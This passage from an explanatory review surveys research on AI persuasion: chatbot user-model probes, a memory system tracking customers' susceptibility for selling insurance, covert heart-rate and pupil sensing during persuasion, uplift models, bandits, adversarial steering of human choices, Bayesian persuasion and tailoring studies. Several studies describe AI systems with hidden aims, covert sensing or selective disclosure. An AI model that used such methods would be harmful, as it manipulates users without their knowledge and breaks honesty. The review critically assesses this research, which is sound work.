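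The dashboard could be wrong about the user and still indicate how the chatbot would behave. It identified one man as a woman, and the chatbot suggested dresses to him. A mistaken user model can matter as much as an accurate one to someone trying to find out why they received a particular answer.

### Whether the probes reveal a user model

Chen and colleagues took the probes' accuracy as evidence that the chatbot has an internal model of its user. But a probe could also succeed by detecting clues in the conversation's wording. If a role-played teenager keeps mentioning homework, the activations will carry traces of the word "homework", and a probe can use those traces even if the model never represents the user's age.

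*How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) tested this by predicting the same attributes from the same conversations without a language model. Its classifier used only the frequencies of words, word pairs and short strings of letters.

| Attribute | Wording alone | Probe on activations |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Gender | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Education | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.96 | 0.97 |

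Every probe score in the table lies within the 95% confidence interval of the score for wording alone. Garg calls the second of these the floor, and suggests judging a probe by how much of the remaining gap it closes:

(probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

For gender, with a ceiling of 1, this is (0.94 − 0.92) / (1 − 0.92), or about a quarter. But because the floor and ceiling are only 0.08 apart, a small error in either score would change the result greatly.

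Some of the cues were unrelated to the attributes. When Garg trained his classifier on conversations written by GPT-3.5 and tested it on conversations written by LLaMa2Chat, its accuracy fell to between 0.76 and 0.90 because it had partly learned how GPT-3.5 portrays certain users, such as women.

The conversations were written to reveal each attribute, so they cannot show whether the chatbot has a user model, and Garg does not conclude that it lacks one. Testing this would require conversations whose wording does not reveal the attribute.

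Garg's comparison does not address the experiment in which Chen and colleagues changed the activations. That experiment shows that the chatbot's answers depend on activations in those directions. It does not show that the activations shift the same way when a poor person writes to the chatbot, although the case of the man who was offered dresses suggests that something similar can happen in ordinary use.

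A company that wants to profile its users hardly needs to care whether the information comes from their wording or from the chatbot's activations. The distinction matters more to an auditor, because a chatbot might treat users differently according to a user model that appears in no database. If probes mostly pick up cues in the text, they are a poor way to check for this.

### A memory designed for persuasion

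A system loses what it infers in a conversation when the conversation ends, unless it keeps a record. Most chatbot memory systems store facts about the user. In *MERIT*, Kirti, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) designed one that also stores how the user responds to persuasion. Their example is an AI agent that sells car insurance to the same customers year after year.

| Memory | What it stores |
|---|---|
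| Session | A summary of each conversation, the customer's income bracket and personality type, and whether the agent persuaded them |
| Latent persuasion state | Estimates of trust, price sensitivity, readiness to decide, commitment, and response to different kinds of appeal |
| Strategy outcomes | A weight for each influence strategy, such as logical or emotional appeals |
| Concessions | Prices, requests for discounts, counter-offers, and which concessions worked |

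The system updates trust and price sensitivity gradually. After each turn, the new value is γ times the old value plus (1 − γ) times the latest signal, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9 and trust stands at 0.50, a turn with a signal of 0.20 lowers it only to 0.47, so one irritable remark barely changes the estimate.

The more ready to decide the customer has seemed over the last few turns, the more weight the system adds to the influence strategy it has just used. The baseline problem also applies here, since a customer who was going to renew anyway will seem ready whatever the agent says.

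MERIT also builds a library of explanations for each customer. For every turn in the earliest 80% of a customer's conversations, a language model writes three possible replies, and GPT-5 picks the most persuasive and explains why it works. In later conversations, the agent's prompt includes the eight most relevant explanations and the stored memories. The agent's model needs no further training, so a company could build something similar with any off-the-shelf model.

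Kirti and colleagues tested MERIT on conversations with 60 invented customers, spanning 2015 to 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro rated the replies for persuasive appeal from 1 to 5. With a small language model, MERIT scored 4.10, compared with 3.25 for the same model without memory and 3.79 for the best alternative. With a much stronger model, MERIT scored 4.74, only slightly more than the 4.68 scored by a simpler method that keeps a running summary of past conversations.

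The tests of individual components are hard to interpret. Removing any one of the four memories, or the library, lowered the small model's score to between 2.24 and 2.57, well below the 3.25 it achieved with no memory. If each part helped, a system with most of the parts should do better than one with none. Kirti and colleagues conclude that the parts depend on each other, but the system may just perform badly when part of its prompt is missing.

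No one in the project was deciding whether to buy insurance. People wrote some of the customers' lines, checked the conversations and rated the replies. Three annotators judged that MERIT did more to advance the sale than the running-summary method in 51 of 75 comparisons and less in 15. Gemini 2.5 Pro generated most of the customers' replies and also scored the agent's persuasive appeal, so a system could do well by producing replies that Gemini rates as persuasive, even if they would not persuade a person. The system's estimates could not be checked against the trust and readiness of real customers.

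### Hidden sensing

A sensor can detect reactions that the user never puts into words. In *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), Wei, Qu and colleagues gave a chatbot access to the heart rate and pupil size of 24 people while it tried to change their minds. The participants wore virtual reality headsets with built-in sensors, so they could not tell from the equipment whether the chatbot was receiving the signals.

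Each participant chose four topics on which they had a clear opinion, such as whether AI belongs in education, and discussed each for six to eight minutes with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued the opposite view. In two of the four conversations, the chatbot also received figures for how much the person's heart rate and pupil size had varied during each turn, along with their resting averages. The first two conversations, one with sensing and one without, took place before participants knew that the chatbot could use these signals.

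In those first two conversations, participants rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 with sensing and 2.33 without, a difference of 1.42 points (95% confidence interval 0.66 to 2.17). Across all conversations that started from a definite opinion, sensing was associated with an extra shift of 0.57 points towards the chatbot's position on a seven-point scale (interval 0.06 to 1.07). Participants moved towards that position in 25 of 47 conversations with sensing and 12 of 46 without. The gap in rated persuasiveness narrowed to 0.33 points after the researchers revealed the sensing, but they always revealed it halfway through, so the order of the conversations may explain the change.

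The signals may not have caused the difference. In the conversations with sensing, the chatbot also had instructions to infer the person's state, choose a suitable tone and adapt its reply. It had no such instructions in the conversations without sensing. Telling any chatbot to pay attention to the other person's feelings might make it more persuasive.

In a preliminary test, four researchers who did not know how each reply had been produced looked for signs that the chatbot was adapting to emotion. They found them in 251 of 252 judgements when the chatbot had both signals and instructions, but in only 38 of 252 when it had the instructions alone. The signals clearly changed what the chatbot wrote, but a chatbot that receives heart-rate figures and an instruction to use them may write more emotionally whatever the figures are. The study could have tested this by giving the chatbot another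 person's signals in some conversations.

With sensing, the chatbot also asked questions in fewer of its replies (on average, 68% contained a question mark, compared with 92% without sensing), and the conversations were shorter. Participants may simply have found direct statements more convincing than repeated questions. Each conversation also covered a different topic, and the sample was small, with 24 people recruited through a university. Wei and colleagues caution against concluding that the chatbot recognised emotions accurately, which they did not test.

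### From a trait or emotion to a response

Suppose the patient from the operation example is wearing a smartwatch, and their heart rate jumps when the assistant writes that 10% of patients die. The assistant might correctly infer that the patient is afraid, but fear could lead them to refuse the operation, read the figures more carefully, or agree at once to get it over with. The heart rate alone does not show which they will do, or whether they would have decided differently if told that 90% survive.

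The same gap exists between personality and susceptibility, as the book-rating experiment showed, and inferring personality from text adds more error. If an inferred score correlates at 0.25 with the actual trait, the best case Zhu and colleagues found, and the trait correlates at 0.30 with the effect of a message, then the inferred score will correlate with that effect at only 0.25 × 0.30 = 0.075, assuming the errors in the score are unrelated to susceptibility.

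The way a person writes may predict how they will respond to a message even when it reveals little about their personality. A system could therefore learn to predict responses directly from text, without inferring personality first. To do this, it would need records of what many people did after receiving randomly assigned messages, which chat histories and heart-rate traces don't provide.

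## Predicting responses and choosing the message

Once a system has records of how people responded to randomly assigned messages, it can estimate which users a message would influence and choose what to tell each of them. Measuring how effects differ between people takes far more data than measuring average effects, and some researchers have begun to test persuasion on simulated people instead.

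### Uplift modelling

An uplift model predicts how much a message changes a person's behaviour, instead of predicting the behaviour itself. Suppose a clinic uses an assistant to encourage patients to book a health check. It sends a reminder to a random half of its patients and records who books. It then fits one predictive model to the patients who received the reminder and another to those who did not. Each model takes a patient's characteristics x, such as age and past attendance, and predicts the probability of booking. For a new patient, the clinic subtracts one prediction from the other:

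τ(x) = μ₁(x) − μ₀(x)

Here μ₁(x) is the predicted probability with the reminder, and μ₀(x) is the predicted probability without it. The difference, τ(x), is the average effect on patients with those characteristics. The clinic uses it in place of the individual effect, which nobody can observe. It ranks its patients by τ(x) and sends the reminder to those at the top. The random assignment prevents differences in patients' keenness from biasing the estimated effect.

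Without a comparison group, targeting the people most likely to book can select people who would have booked anyway. The invented figures below illustrate this for four groups of 1,000 patients each.

| Patients | Book without reminder | Book with reminder | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular attenders | 90% | 91% | +1 point |
| Occasional attenders | 40% | 55% | +15 points |
| Never attended | 5% | 7% | +2 points |
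| Anxious about results | 30% | 22% | −8 points |

If the clinic can send only 1,000 reminders and chooses the patients most likely to book, it will remind the regular attenders. Of these, 910 will book, but 900 would have booked without a reminder. If it reminds the occasional attenders instead, only 550 will book, but that is 150 more than would have booked without a reminder. A manager who counts bookings among recipients would choose to remind the regular attenders, even though this adds fewer bookings. Reminding all 4,000 patients adds only 100 bookings, because the reminder puts off some of the anxious patients.

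Marketers call these four groups sure things, persuadables, lost causes and sleeping dogs. As with the lung cancer figures, a group's average can hide people who respond in opposite ways, even though the names suggest fixed types of person.

An assistant that answers a question chooses how to word its answer and doesn't have to ration a limited supply of messages. In the operation example, μ₁ would be the probability that a patient agrees after reading that 90% survive, and μ₀ the probability that the patient agrees after reading that 10% die. The sign of the difference then shows which wording would get more patients like this one to agree.

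### Causal forests and held-out data

Subtracting one prediction from the other can estimate the effect poorly. Each model is fitted to predict bookings, so it may rely mostly on past attendance, which predicts bookings well, and miss a characteristic that matters only for the effect. The subtraction also combines the errors of both predictions. If each prediction is typically off by 5 points and the errors are independent, the difference is typically off by about 7, which is larger than many real effects.

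A causal forest directly models how the reminder's effect differs between patients. It consists of many decision trees, each of which sorts patients by yes-or-no questions, such as whether they are over 60. Each tree uses the questions that best separate patients on whom the reminder has a large effect from those on whom it has a small one, whereas an ordinary decision tree separates patients who book from those who don't. Each branch ends in a group of similar patients, some of whom were randomly assigned to receive the reminder. The estimated effect for the group is the difference in booking rates between those who received it and those who didn't.

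A tree built by testing hundreds of questions will contain some groups in which the reminder seemed to work well only by luck. To guard against this, each tree can use one part of its data to choose the questions and another to estimate the effects. The forest combines thousands of trees grown on different random samples. Its estimate for a new patient gives the most weight to people who most often end up in the same group as that patient, so the data determine which similarities between people matter.

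To check the model, the clinic can set aside some of the randomised data before fitting the model. It then ranks the held-out patients by predicted effect, divides them into, say, five groups, and compares booking rates with and without the reminder in each. Suppose the model predicts an average effect of 15 points for the top group, but 46% of patients in that group booked with the reminder and 40% without, a difference of only 6 points. If the effects in the other groups are smaller still, the model has correctly placed the most responsive patients in the top group but overestimated the effect on them. If the effect is about the same in all five groups, the model is useless for targeting, even if it accurately predicts who books.

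Held-out data can also show whether choosing a wording for each patient would work better than using one wording for everyone. If two wordings are assigned at random, about half the patients will receive the one the model would have chosen for them. Their average response estimates the average if all patients received the model's choice, and the clinic can compare it with the average response to the better single wording. A model can correctly identify differences between patients and still fail this test if the same wording works best for nearly everyone.

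### How much data individual differences require

The amount of data needed follows from a short calculation. Suppose about half of people agree to a request and a researcher sends one of two messages to each of n people, split equally. The estimated effect then has a standard error of about 1/√n. For an 80% chance of a significant result in a 5% test, the true effect must be about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for the test and 0.84 for the power). To detect an average effect of 10 percentage points:

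2.8 / √n = 0.10, so √n = 28 and n = 784

Now suppose the 10-point average hides a difference between two equally large groups, with an effect of 12.5 points in one and 7.5 in the other. Statisticians call such a difference an interaction. Its standard error is 2/√n, twice as large as before, because each group's effect comes from half the people and the errors of both estimates count. The difference is also only 5 points:

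2.8 × 2 / √n = 0.05, so √n = 112 and n = 12,544

According to *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023), estimating an interaction takes sixteen times as many people as estimating a main effect, because the standard error is twice as large and the interaction is assumed to be half as large. The same kind of arithmetic applies to trials that combine two treatments. *Design, analysis and presentation of factorial randomised controlled trials* reports that detecting an interaction of 0.6 standard deviations takes 664 people, while detecting one a quarter of that size takes 10,624.

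A trial with 784 people would have only about a 10% chance of detecting the 5-point difference. An estimate has to reach about 14 points to be significant in a trial of that size, so any significant result in the right direction would be nearly three times the true difference or more.

The number of people a study needs depends heavily on the assumed size of the interaction. If the message had an effect of 20 points in one group and none in the other, the average would still be 10 points, but 784 people would be enough to detect the difference between the groups. Studies of individual differences are therefore most practical when a message works very well on some people and fails or backfires on others.

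To detect a 10-point effect on a single user by the same standard, a system would have to send that user 784 messages, half of each kind. At one message a day, this would take more than two years, and the user could easily change in that time.

An estimate for one user is therefore mostly an estimate for people who resemble them, and the number of such people falls quickly as resemblance is defined more narrowly. Ten yes-or-no traits divide people into 1,024 groups. If 12,544 people were spread evenly across them, each group would have about 12 members, and its estimated effect would have a standard error of 29 points. A platform that ran the same experiment on 100 million users would have nearly 100,000 in each group and a standard error of about 0.3 points. Large companies could therefore measure group differences far more precisely than most academic studies can.

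### Choosing messages while learning

A system can benefit from estimates that are too uncertain to meet the usual statistical standards. If it always sends the message with the higher estimated effect, it will choose correctly more often than not, and its mistakes will make little difference when two messages work about equally well.

Contextual bandits are algorithms that choose messages while still learning which ones work. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", slang for a slot machine, because a gambler can only find out which machine pays best by playing them. In each round, the system uses what it has recorded about the user (the context) to choose a message (the action), then receives a number that represents the result (the reward), such as 1 for a booking and 0 for none. It observes the reward only for the message it sent, so it must sometimes try one that currently looks worse,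 which researchers call exploration.

A simple way to explore is to pick a message at random one time in ten. Thompson sampling explores more selectively. The system draws a random value from the probability distribution for each message's success rate and sends the message with the highest value. For the hotel visitor whose profile was updated with Beta distributions, there was about an 8% chance that consensus worked better than authority. Thompson sampling would therefore send that visitor a consensus message about 8% of the time, and less often if those messages kept failing.

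The hotel system kept separate estimates for each visitor. A contextual bandit usually fits one model that predicts the reward from both the context and the message, so one user's response also changes the predictions for similar users.

Exploration also produces useful data for later analysis if the system records how likely it was to send each message. Analysts can then correct for the system's tendency to send messages to users who already seemed receptive. For example, a response to a message that had an 8% chance of being sent would count 1/0.08 = 12.5 times. The corrected estimates can be noisy because responses to a few unlikely messages carry so much weight.

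The operator decides what counts as a reward. If the clinic records only bookings, the bandit will favour messages that produce bookings, whether they inform patients or frighten them.

### Steering people over several turns

An ordinary bandit algorithm treats each message as separate, but one message can change how a person responds to the next. A salesperson may concede a small point to gain trust before making a larger request. Reinforcement learning can discover such tactics because it trains a system to maximise the total reward over a whole interaction. This training usually requires far more interactions than people could provide, so researchers can train the system on a model of people.

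In *Models that learn how humans learn*, Dezfouli, Griffiths and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network to predict a person's next choice from their earlier choices and rewards. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) used such networks to steer people. For each of three tasks, they fitted a network to records of people doing the task, trained a second system, the adversary, to influence the network's choices, and tested the adversary on new people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk.

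| Task | What the adversary controlled | People whose data trained the network | People tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose one of two squares | Which choices earned a reward | 484 | 157 | Chose the target square 70% of the time |
| Press a key for one shape but not another | The order of the shapes | 770 | 139 | 11.7 errors on average, against 9.5 with a random order |
| Invest money with a partner | How much the partner repaid | 232 | 209 with a selfish adversary, 155 with a fair one | Selfish version earned more, and fair version made earnings more equal |

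In the first task, the adversary had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, so it influenced people's choices through the timing of rewards rather than their number. In simulations, it rewarded the target early on, until the simulated person settled on it. It then assigned the other square's rewards when the person was unlikely to choose that square and discover them. Some simulated people tended to return to the target after the other square gave them no reward, so the adversary assigned that square's rewards just after they had left it.

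With equal rewards, one might expect 50% rather than 70%. The adversary achieved 76.4% against the simulated people, so about three-quarters of its effect above 50% carried over to real people. An adversary trained on a standard learning algorithm, with no human data, achieved only 58.1% against the same simulated people, because it had learned to exploit weaknesses in that algorithm that people mostly do not share.

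In the second task, the adversary received no information about the person it was influencing, so it could not tailor its choices to them. It increased errors by 23% using only what the network had learned about people in general, mainly by placing more of the rare shapes towards the end, when people were more likely to make mistakes.

In each of the investment task's ten rounds, the person received 20 units of money and could send some to the adversary. The experimenters tripled that amount, and the adversary chose how much to return. The selfish version repaid generously at first, then much less, and nothing in the final round. The fair version, built by the same method, also made large early repayments to build trust, but later set its repayments to balance the two sides' earnings.

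Pressing keys for small rewards is very different from discussing an operation. People had little reason to care which square they chose, and the networks that imitated them had at most ten units. The adversary also controlled rewards, whereas an assistant mostly controls words. *Attractor Inversion* examines similar steering in the first two tasks with networks of only four units, and proposes a way to audit whether a reward schedule covertly steers people.

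### Choosing which information to reveal

A system can also influence people by selecting which information to give them, even if they reason perfectly. The economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow developed a theory of this in 2011, called Bayesian persuasion. In their model, a sender commits to a rule for what to report in each possible situation. The receiver knows the rule, reads the report, updates their belief by Bayes' rule and takes whichever action then seems best. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* uses this theory to evaluate language models.

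The standard example is a prosecutor who wants a judge to convict. Suppose 30% of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts when the probability of guilt is at least 50%. Without evidence, the judge acquits everyone. If an investigation always reveals the truth, the judge convicts 30%. But the prosecutor can design one that reports "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones. The probability that a defendant with a "guilty" report is guilty is then:

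0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.5

This is just enough for a conviction. The investigation reports "guilty" in 60% of cases, so the judge convicts 60% of defendants while knowing that only 30% are guilty.

The judge has no false belief about how reliable the reports are, but only the prosecutor benefits from the investigation. Acquitting everyone would be wrong in 30% of cases, and relying on the reports is also wrong in 30%, because half of the convicted defendants are innocent.

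To design the investigation, the prosecutor has to know the judge's prior belief, which is the probability of guilt the judge assigns before seeing the report. If only 20% of defendants were guilty and the judge knew this, a "guilty" report from the original investigation would raise the probability to 37%, and the judge would still acquit everyone. An investigation designed for that prior would report "guilty" for one in four innocent defendants and lead to convictions in 40% of cases. If 40% of defendants were guilty, the original investigation would lead to convictions in 66% of cases, but one designed for that prior would lead to convictions in 80%.

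*Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) considers a prosecutor who does not know the prior, only that the court convicts 40% of defendants. Under the 50% rule, the share of defendants who are guilty could then be anywhere from 20% to almost 70%. It is 20% if each convicted defendant had a 50% chance of being guilty and each acquitted defendant was certainly innocent. It is almost 70% if each convicted defendant was certainly guilty and each acquitted defendant had just under a 50% chance of being guilty. To make sure that a "guilty" report always leads to a conviction, the prosecutor would have to assume the 20% figure, and would then miss convictions if the judge was easier to convince. A user model could remove this uncertainty. If an assistant can estimate how likely a patient already thinks an operation is to help, it can estimate how much encouraging information the patient would need to agree.

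The theory also assumes that the receiver, here the judge, knows how the investigation works. A judge who wrongly believed that it always revealed the truth would convict every time it reported "guilty", so the prosecutor could design it to always report "guilty". Users often lack the protection this knowledge gives the judge, because they generally do not know an assistant's rule for choosing what to tell them. Timing can also matter. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* describes a case where the situation changes over time and the sender does best by withholding news until the receiver is about to change course, and then revealing it only some of the time.

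### Predicting a user's belief change

Outside such models, a system has to predict how a person's belief will change. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) tested language models on this using a dataset called PUPPET. Each of 1,035 people in the United States and Britain chose an everyday question, such as whether to start investing, and discussed it with GPT-4o for five to ten turns. In four of the six conditions, GPT-4o had a hidden aim that was either beneficial or harmful, such as encouraging needless spending. Participants rated their agreement with a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

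Four language models then predicted each participant's final rating from the conversation and the starting rating. They also made predictions with a profile that included the participant's demographics and Big Five scores. The table shows how strongly the predicted changes in rating correlated with the real ones.

| Model | Correlation without profile | Correlation with profile | Average change predicted without profile (actual: 3.3) |
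|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.45 | 2.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.44 | 0.43 | 6.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.41 | 0.41 | 5.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 3.2 |

Even the best correlation accounts for only about 21% of the variation in belief change. The changes had a standard deviation of about 22 points, so predicting the average change for everyone would have given a typical error of about 22 points, compared with 20 for GPT-4o. The starting ratings may explain some of the models' accuracy, since a person who begins at 95 has little room to move up. All four models are well behind the best current ones, which may predict better.

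The profiles hardly improved the predictions, except for a modest gain with DeepSeek. This suggests that demographics and personality add little to predictions of susceptibility, at least when the system can also read the conversation. It was mainly GPT-4o that underestimated how much people's beliefs changed, although the abstract says this of the models generally. Gemini and Llama predicted considerably larger changes than occurred.

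Choosing a message is harder than the task these models were given. Their input was the whole conversation, including the participant's replies, which could show that the participant had already changed their mind. A system choosing its next message has to predict the response to each message it might send before sending one. The models also predicted total belief change, which is not the same as susceptibility.

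Shen and colleagues also assessed the conversations with four existing measures of manipulation or persuasion. Only a general rating of persuasiveness correlated significantly with the size of the belief change (r = 0.14), so manipulative wording predicted poorly how much people's beliefs changed.

### Simulated people

Studies with real people are slow and expensive, so researchers also use language models to play the person being persuaded, called the receiver. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* trained small models by rewarding them when the receiver moved towards the position they argued for. They became about as persuasive as much larger models, and the improvement carried over to other simulated receivers. 45 people read transcripts and generally judged the receiver's changes of opinion to be reasonable in direction and size. This makes the receiver believable but does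 not show that the trained models would persuade people.

Zhuang, Zhang and Zhou (2026) argue in *A Thousand Faces* that a simulated person needs reasons for their views. In their example, two people find camping exhausting, one because the tent leaked and the other because they had to do all the shopping, driving and cooking. Promising a better tent answers only the first complaint. Their benchmark has 1,000 characters with detailed histories across 200 topics. Depending on the method and models, a language model persuaded between 5% and 49% of them, compared with 65% to 100% on three earlier benchmarks. The characters may not be the only reason for the lower rates, because each benchmark kept its own definition of success and this one counted only explicit acceptance with no unmet conditions.

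The results also depended on which model played the characters and judged the outcome. With the same persuader and method, the success rate was 10% with Qwen3.6 in that role, 37% with DeepSeek and 49% with GPT-5 nano. The characters' histories were the same each time, so at most one of these rates could match the rate among real people with those histories.

Detailed histories made the characters more consistent. Their backgrounds supported 85% of the personal claims they made, compared with 63% when the model received only a basic identity and opinion. Three graduate students also found the characters' reasons easier to recognise than those of characters from an earlier benchmark. But even a consistent, recognisable character can be swayed by arguments that would not persuade a real person.

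Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, specify how a simulated person updates their beliefs instead of writing a life story. One of the equations they use is Grether's model, which can be written in terms of odds:

posterior odds = (likelihood ratio)^β × (prior odds)^α

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the defendant is guilty than if they are innocent. When α and β are both 1, this is Bayes' rule. A person with β below 1 reacts too little to evidence, and one with α below 1 gives too little weight to their prior belief. In the prosecutor example, a "guilty" report has a likelihood ratio of 7/3. A judge with β = 0.5 and α = 1 would put the probability of guilt at 40% instead of 50%, and acquit. An investigation designed for this judge could lead to convictions in at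 most 43% of cases, compared with 60% for a judge who follows Bayes' rule.

Large models could broadly follow such equations when a prompt included them, while small models needed further training. But even when told to use Bayes' rule, models convicted the defendant more often if the strongest evidence came first, although order should not matter under that rule. Cheng and colleagues also trained small models to persuade simulated receivers. Models trained on receivers with a mixture of updating rules changed beliefs by 2.5% to 12% more than those trained only on Bayesian receivers.

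They made one comparison with real decisions, using 56,623 cases from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. They estimated α and β from the verdicts in each court session and gave these values to language models. Stronger models matched the real verdicts roughly 4.7% to 9.1% better with the equations than with a description of the judge's persona. The equations had an advantage because their values came from the court's own verdicts. The simulated people in the experiments by Dezfouli and colleagues were likewise based on records of real people doing the same task. Such simulations can get more use out of human data, but they still need that data.

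## Whether tailoring to the individual increases influence

Simulated people cannot show whether tailoring changes what real people believe and do. The clearest test randomly assigns real people to receive either a message tailored to them or an equally well-written generic one. Many studies use a different comparison. If the other message is tailored to someone else, tailoring can look effective only because the mismatched message puts people off. This may have happened in the snacking trial, where matched messages did better than mismatched ones but no better than a random mix. If a person wrote the other message, the language model's message may do better because it is better written, even if the model has no information about the reader.

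### Personality

The best-known evidence for matching messages to personality comes from advertising on Facebook. In *Psychological targeting as an effective approach to digital mass persuasion*, Matz, Kosinski and colleagues (2017) ran three campaigns that reached more than 3.5 million people. They targeted users by extraversion or openness, based on their Facebook likes. Ads that matched the trait got up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases than mismatched or untailored ads.

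*Field studies of psychologically targeted ads face threats to internal validity* (Eckles, Gordon and Johnson, 2018) objects that Facebook does not show ads at random. Its delivery system favours people it predicts will respond to each ad, so the people who saw the matched ad may have differed from those who saw the other one. That difference, rather than the content of the ads, could explain the extra purchases.

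For *Persuasion for Good*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2019) collected 1,017 online chats in which one person tried to persuade another to donate to a children's charity, along with questionnaires about the participants' personality and values. They looked for links between these traits, the persuaders' strategies and the donations, as a step towards a chatbot that would tailor its appeals. But they did not assign the strategies at random, so the data cannot show how someone would have responded to a different appeal.

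Language models then made it easy to write a version for each personality. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT write messages to fit people's psychological profiles. Across four studies with 1,788 people in total, these messages had significantly more influence than non-personalised ones. This is some of the strongest evidence that tailoring helps, although the participants were spread across seven sub-studies, with an average of about 255 people in each.

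*LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) also matched ads to personality, but compared a model's tailored ads with tailored ads by human experts. Participants preferred the model's ads 51% of the time, which suggests that a model can write tailored ads about as well as experts. Because both sets of ads were tailored, the result doesn't show whether tailoring helps. In a second study, which used untailored ads with general appeals such as authority and consensus, participants preferred the model's ads 59% of the time.

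### Demographics

Political campaigns have long tried to send different messages to different groups of voters, which is called microtargeting. Hackenburg and Margetts, in *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), restate their earlier finding that using a language model to tailor political messages to people's demographic attributes did not make the messages more persuasive. They add that they tested only one model and one way of prompting it, and that their result may be a lower bound on what such models can do. Argyle, Busby and colleagues, in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (2025), likewise found that microtargeted messages on controversial American issues were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

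A study of debates seemed to show the opposite. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 900 people debated a proposition, such as that students should have to wear school uniforms, with either GPT-4 or another person. Each participant argued a randomly assigned side. In half of the debates, the opponent received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation, and GPT-4 had instructions to use these details to make its arguments more convincing. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

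The researchers measured how far participants ended up on their opponent's side. Compared with an ordinary human opponent, GPT-4 with personal information raised the odds of greater agreement by 81% (95% confidence interval 26% to 161%). Odds of 1.81 to 1 correspond to a probability of 64%, which is why reports of the study often state that personalised GPT-4 beat people 64% of the time. (The figure leaves out cases where the two were equally persuasive.)

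But this comparison changes both who the opponent is and what the opponent knows. GPT-4 without personal information raised the odds by an estimated 22%, and human opponents who had it lowered them by an estimated 16%, but neither result was statistically significant. Isolating the effect of tailoring requires comparing GPT-4 with and without the information, and only 150 people debated each version.

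The original paper reported that difference as significant (P = 0.04). Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Author Correction*, later corrected a calculation error, which changed the value to 0.07. Tailoring raised the odds by an estimated 49%, but the confidence interval runs from a 3% decrease to a 128% increase. The researchers now say that this comparison cannot show conclusively that personalisation helps. The estimate is still large, so the study was probably too small to answer the question, and it should not count as evidence that tailoring fails.

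It is also unclear what GPT-4 did with the information. Salvi and colleagues measured features of its arguments such as analytical language, emotional tone and readability, and found very similar patterns whether or not the model had a profile.

*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) tested donation appeals that were tailored to the recipient's demographic group, generic, or tailored to the wrong group. Wrongly tailored appeals did worse than the other two kinds in both of its studies. Correctly tailored appeals did better than generic ones only in the second study, where American participants wrote the appeals for their own demographic group. In the first study, the writers had to address several groups, and the paper suggests that this made their tailoring worse.

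That explanation came after the results, but the harm from wrong tailoring matters to any system that guesses who its users are. Suppose a correct match adds 5 points to a message's effect and a wrong match takes away 10. If p is the share of users the system identifies correctly, tailoring helps on average only when

5p > 10(1 − p), or p > 2/3

The language model that inferred gender from ChatGPT histories mistook 165 of 360 women for men. If it had tailored messages to those women on that basis, the messages would have influenced them less than generic ones.

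The only meta-analysis among these studies, *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025), combined 12 estimates from seven studies with 17,422 participants. It found almost no difference in persuasiveness between language models and people (0.02 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09). Only one of the seven studies, the debate experiment by Salvi and colleagues, used personalisation, so the pooled result cannot show whether tailored messages are more persuasive than generic ones.

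### Prior opinions and stated reasons

Someone's reasons for holding a view ought to be more useful to a persuader than their age or education. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested this with 76,977 adults in Britain, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with statements about an issue from 0 to 100 and explained their view. They then talked to a model that argued for a particular position and rated the statements again.

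The researchers tried three ways of personalising the conversation. In the simplest, they included the participant's initial rating and explanation in the model's prompt. In another, they trained models further on conversations that came with this information and nine other details, such as age, political party and trust in AI. In the third, a separate reward model predicted how much each of at least 12 candidate replies would change the participant's opinion, and chose the one with the largest predicted effect at every turn. It did this sometimes with the personal information and sometimes without.

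Across all three methods, personalisation increased persuasion by 0.43 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and its estimated effect did not exceed 1 point for any method in any study. The average conversation shifted opinions by 9.4 points, so personalisation added about a twentieth of that, much less than other changes did.

| Change | Gain in persuasion (percentage points) |
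|---|---|
| Giving the model personal information | 0.43 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.59 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Choosing replies with a reward model (open models) | 2.32 |
| A conversation with GPT-4o instead of a 200-word message | 2.94 |
| The March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.50 |

These gains come from different parts of the study, so they are only roughly comparable. The reward model, for example, added just 0.63 points on average to commercial models, which their developers had already trained extensively.

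Two of the prompts that told models how to argue involved tailoring. One told the model to appeal to the participant's core moral values, and the other to draw out the participant's views before arguing. Both were significantly less persuasive than a prompt that only told the model to be as persuasive as it could. The most persuasive prompt asked for facts and evidence, although with the newer GPT-4o it reduced the share of accurate claims from 78% to 62%.

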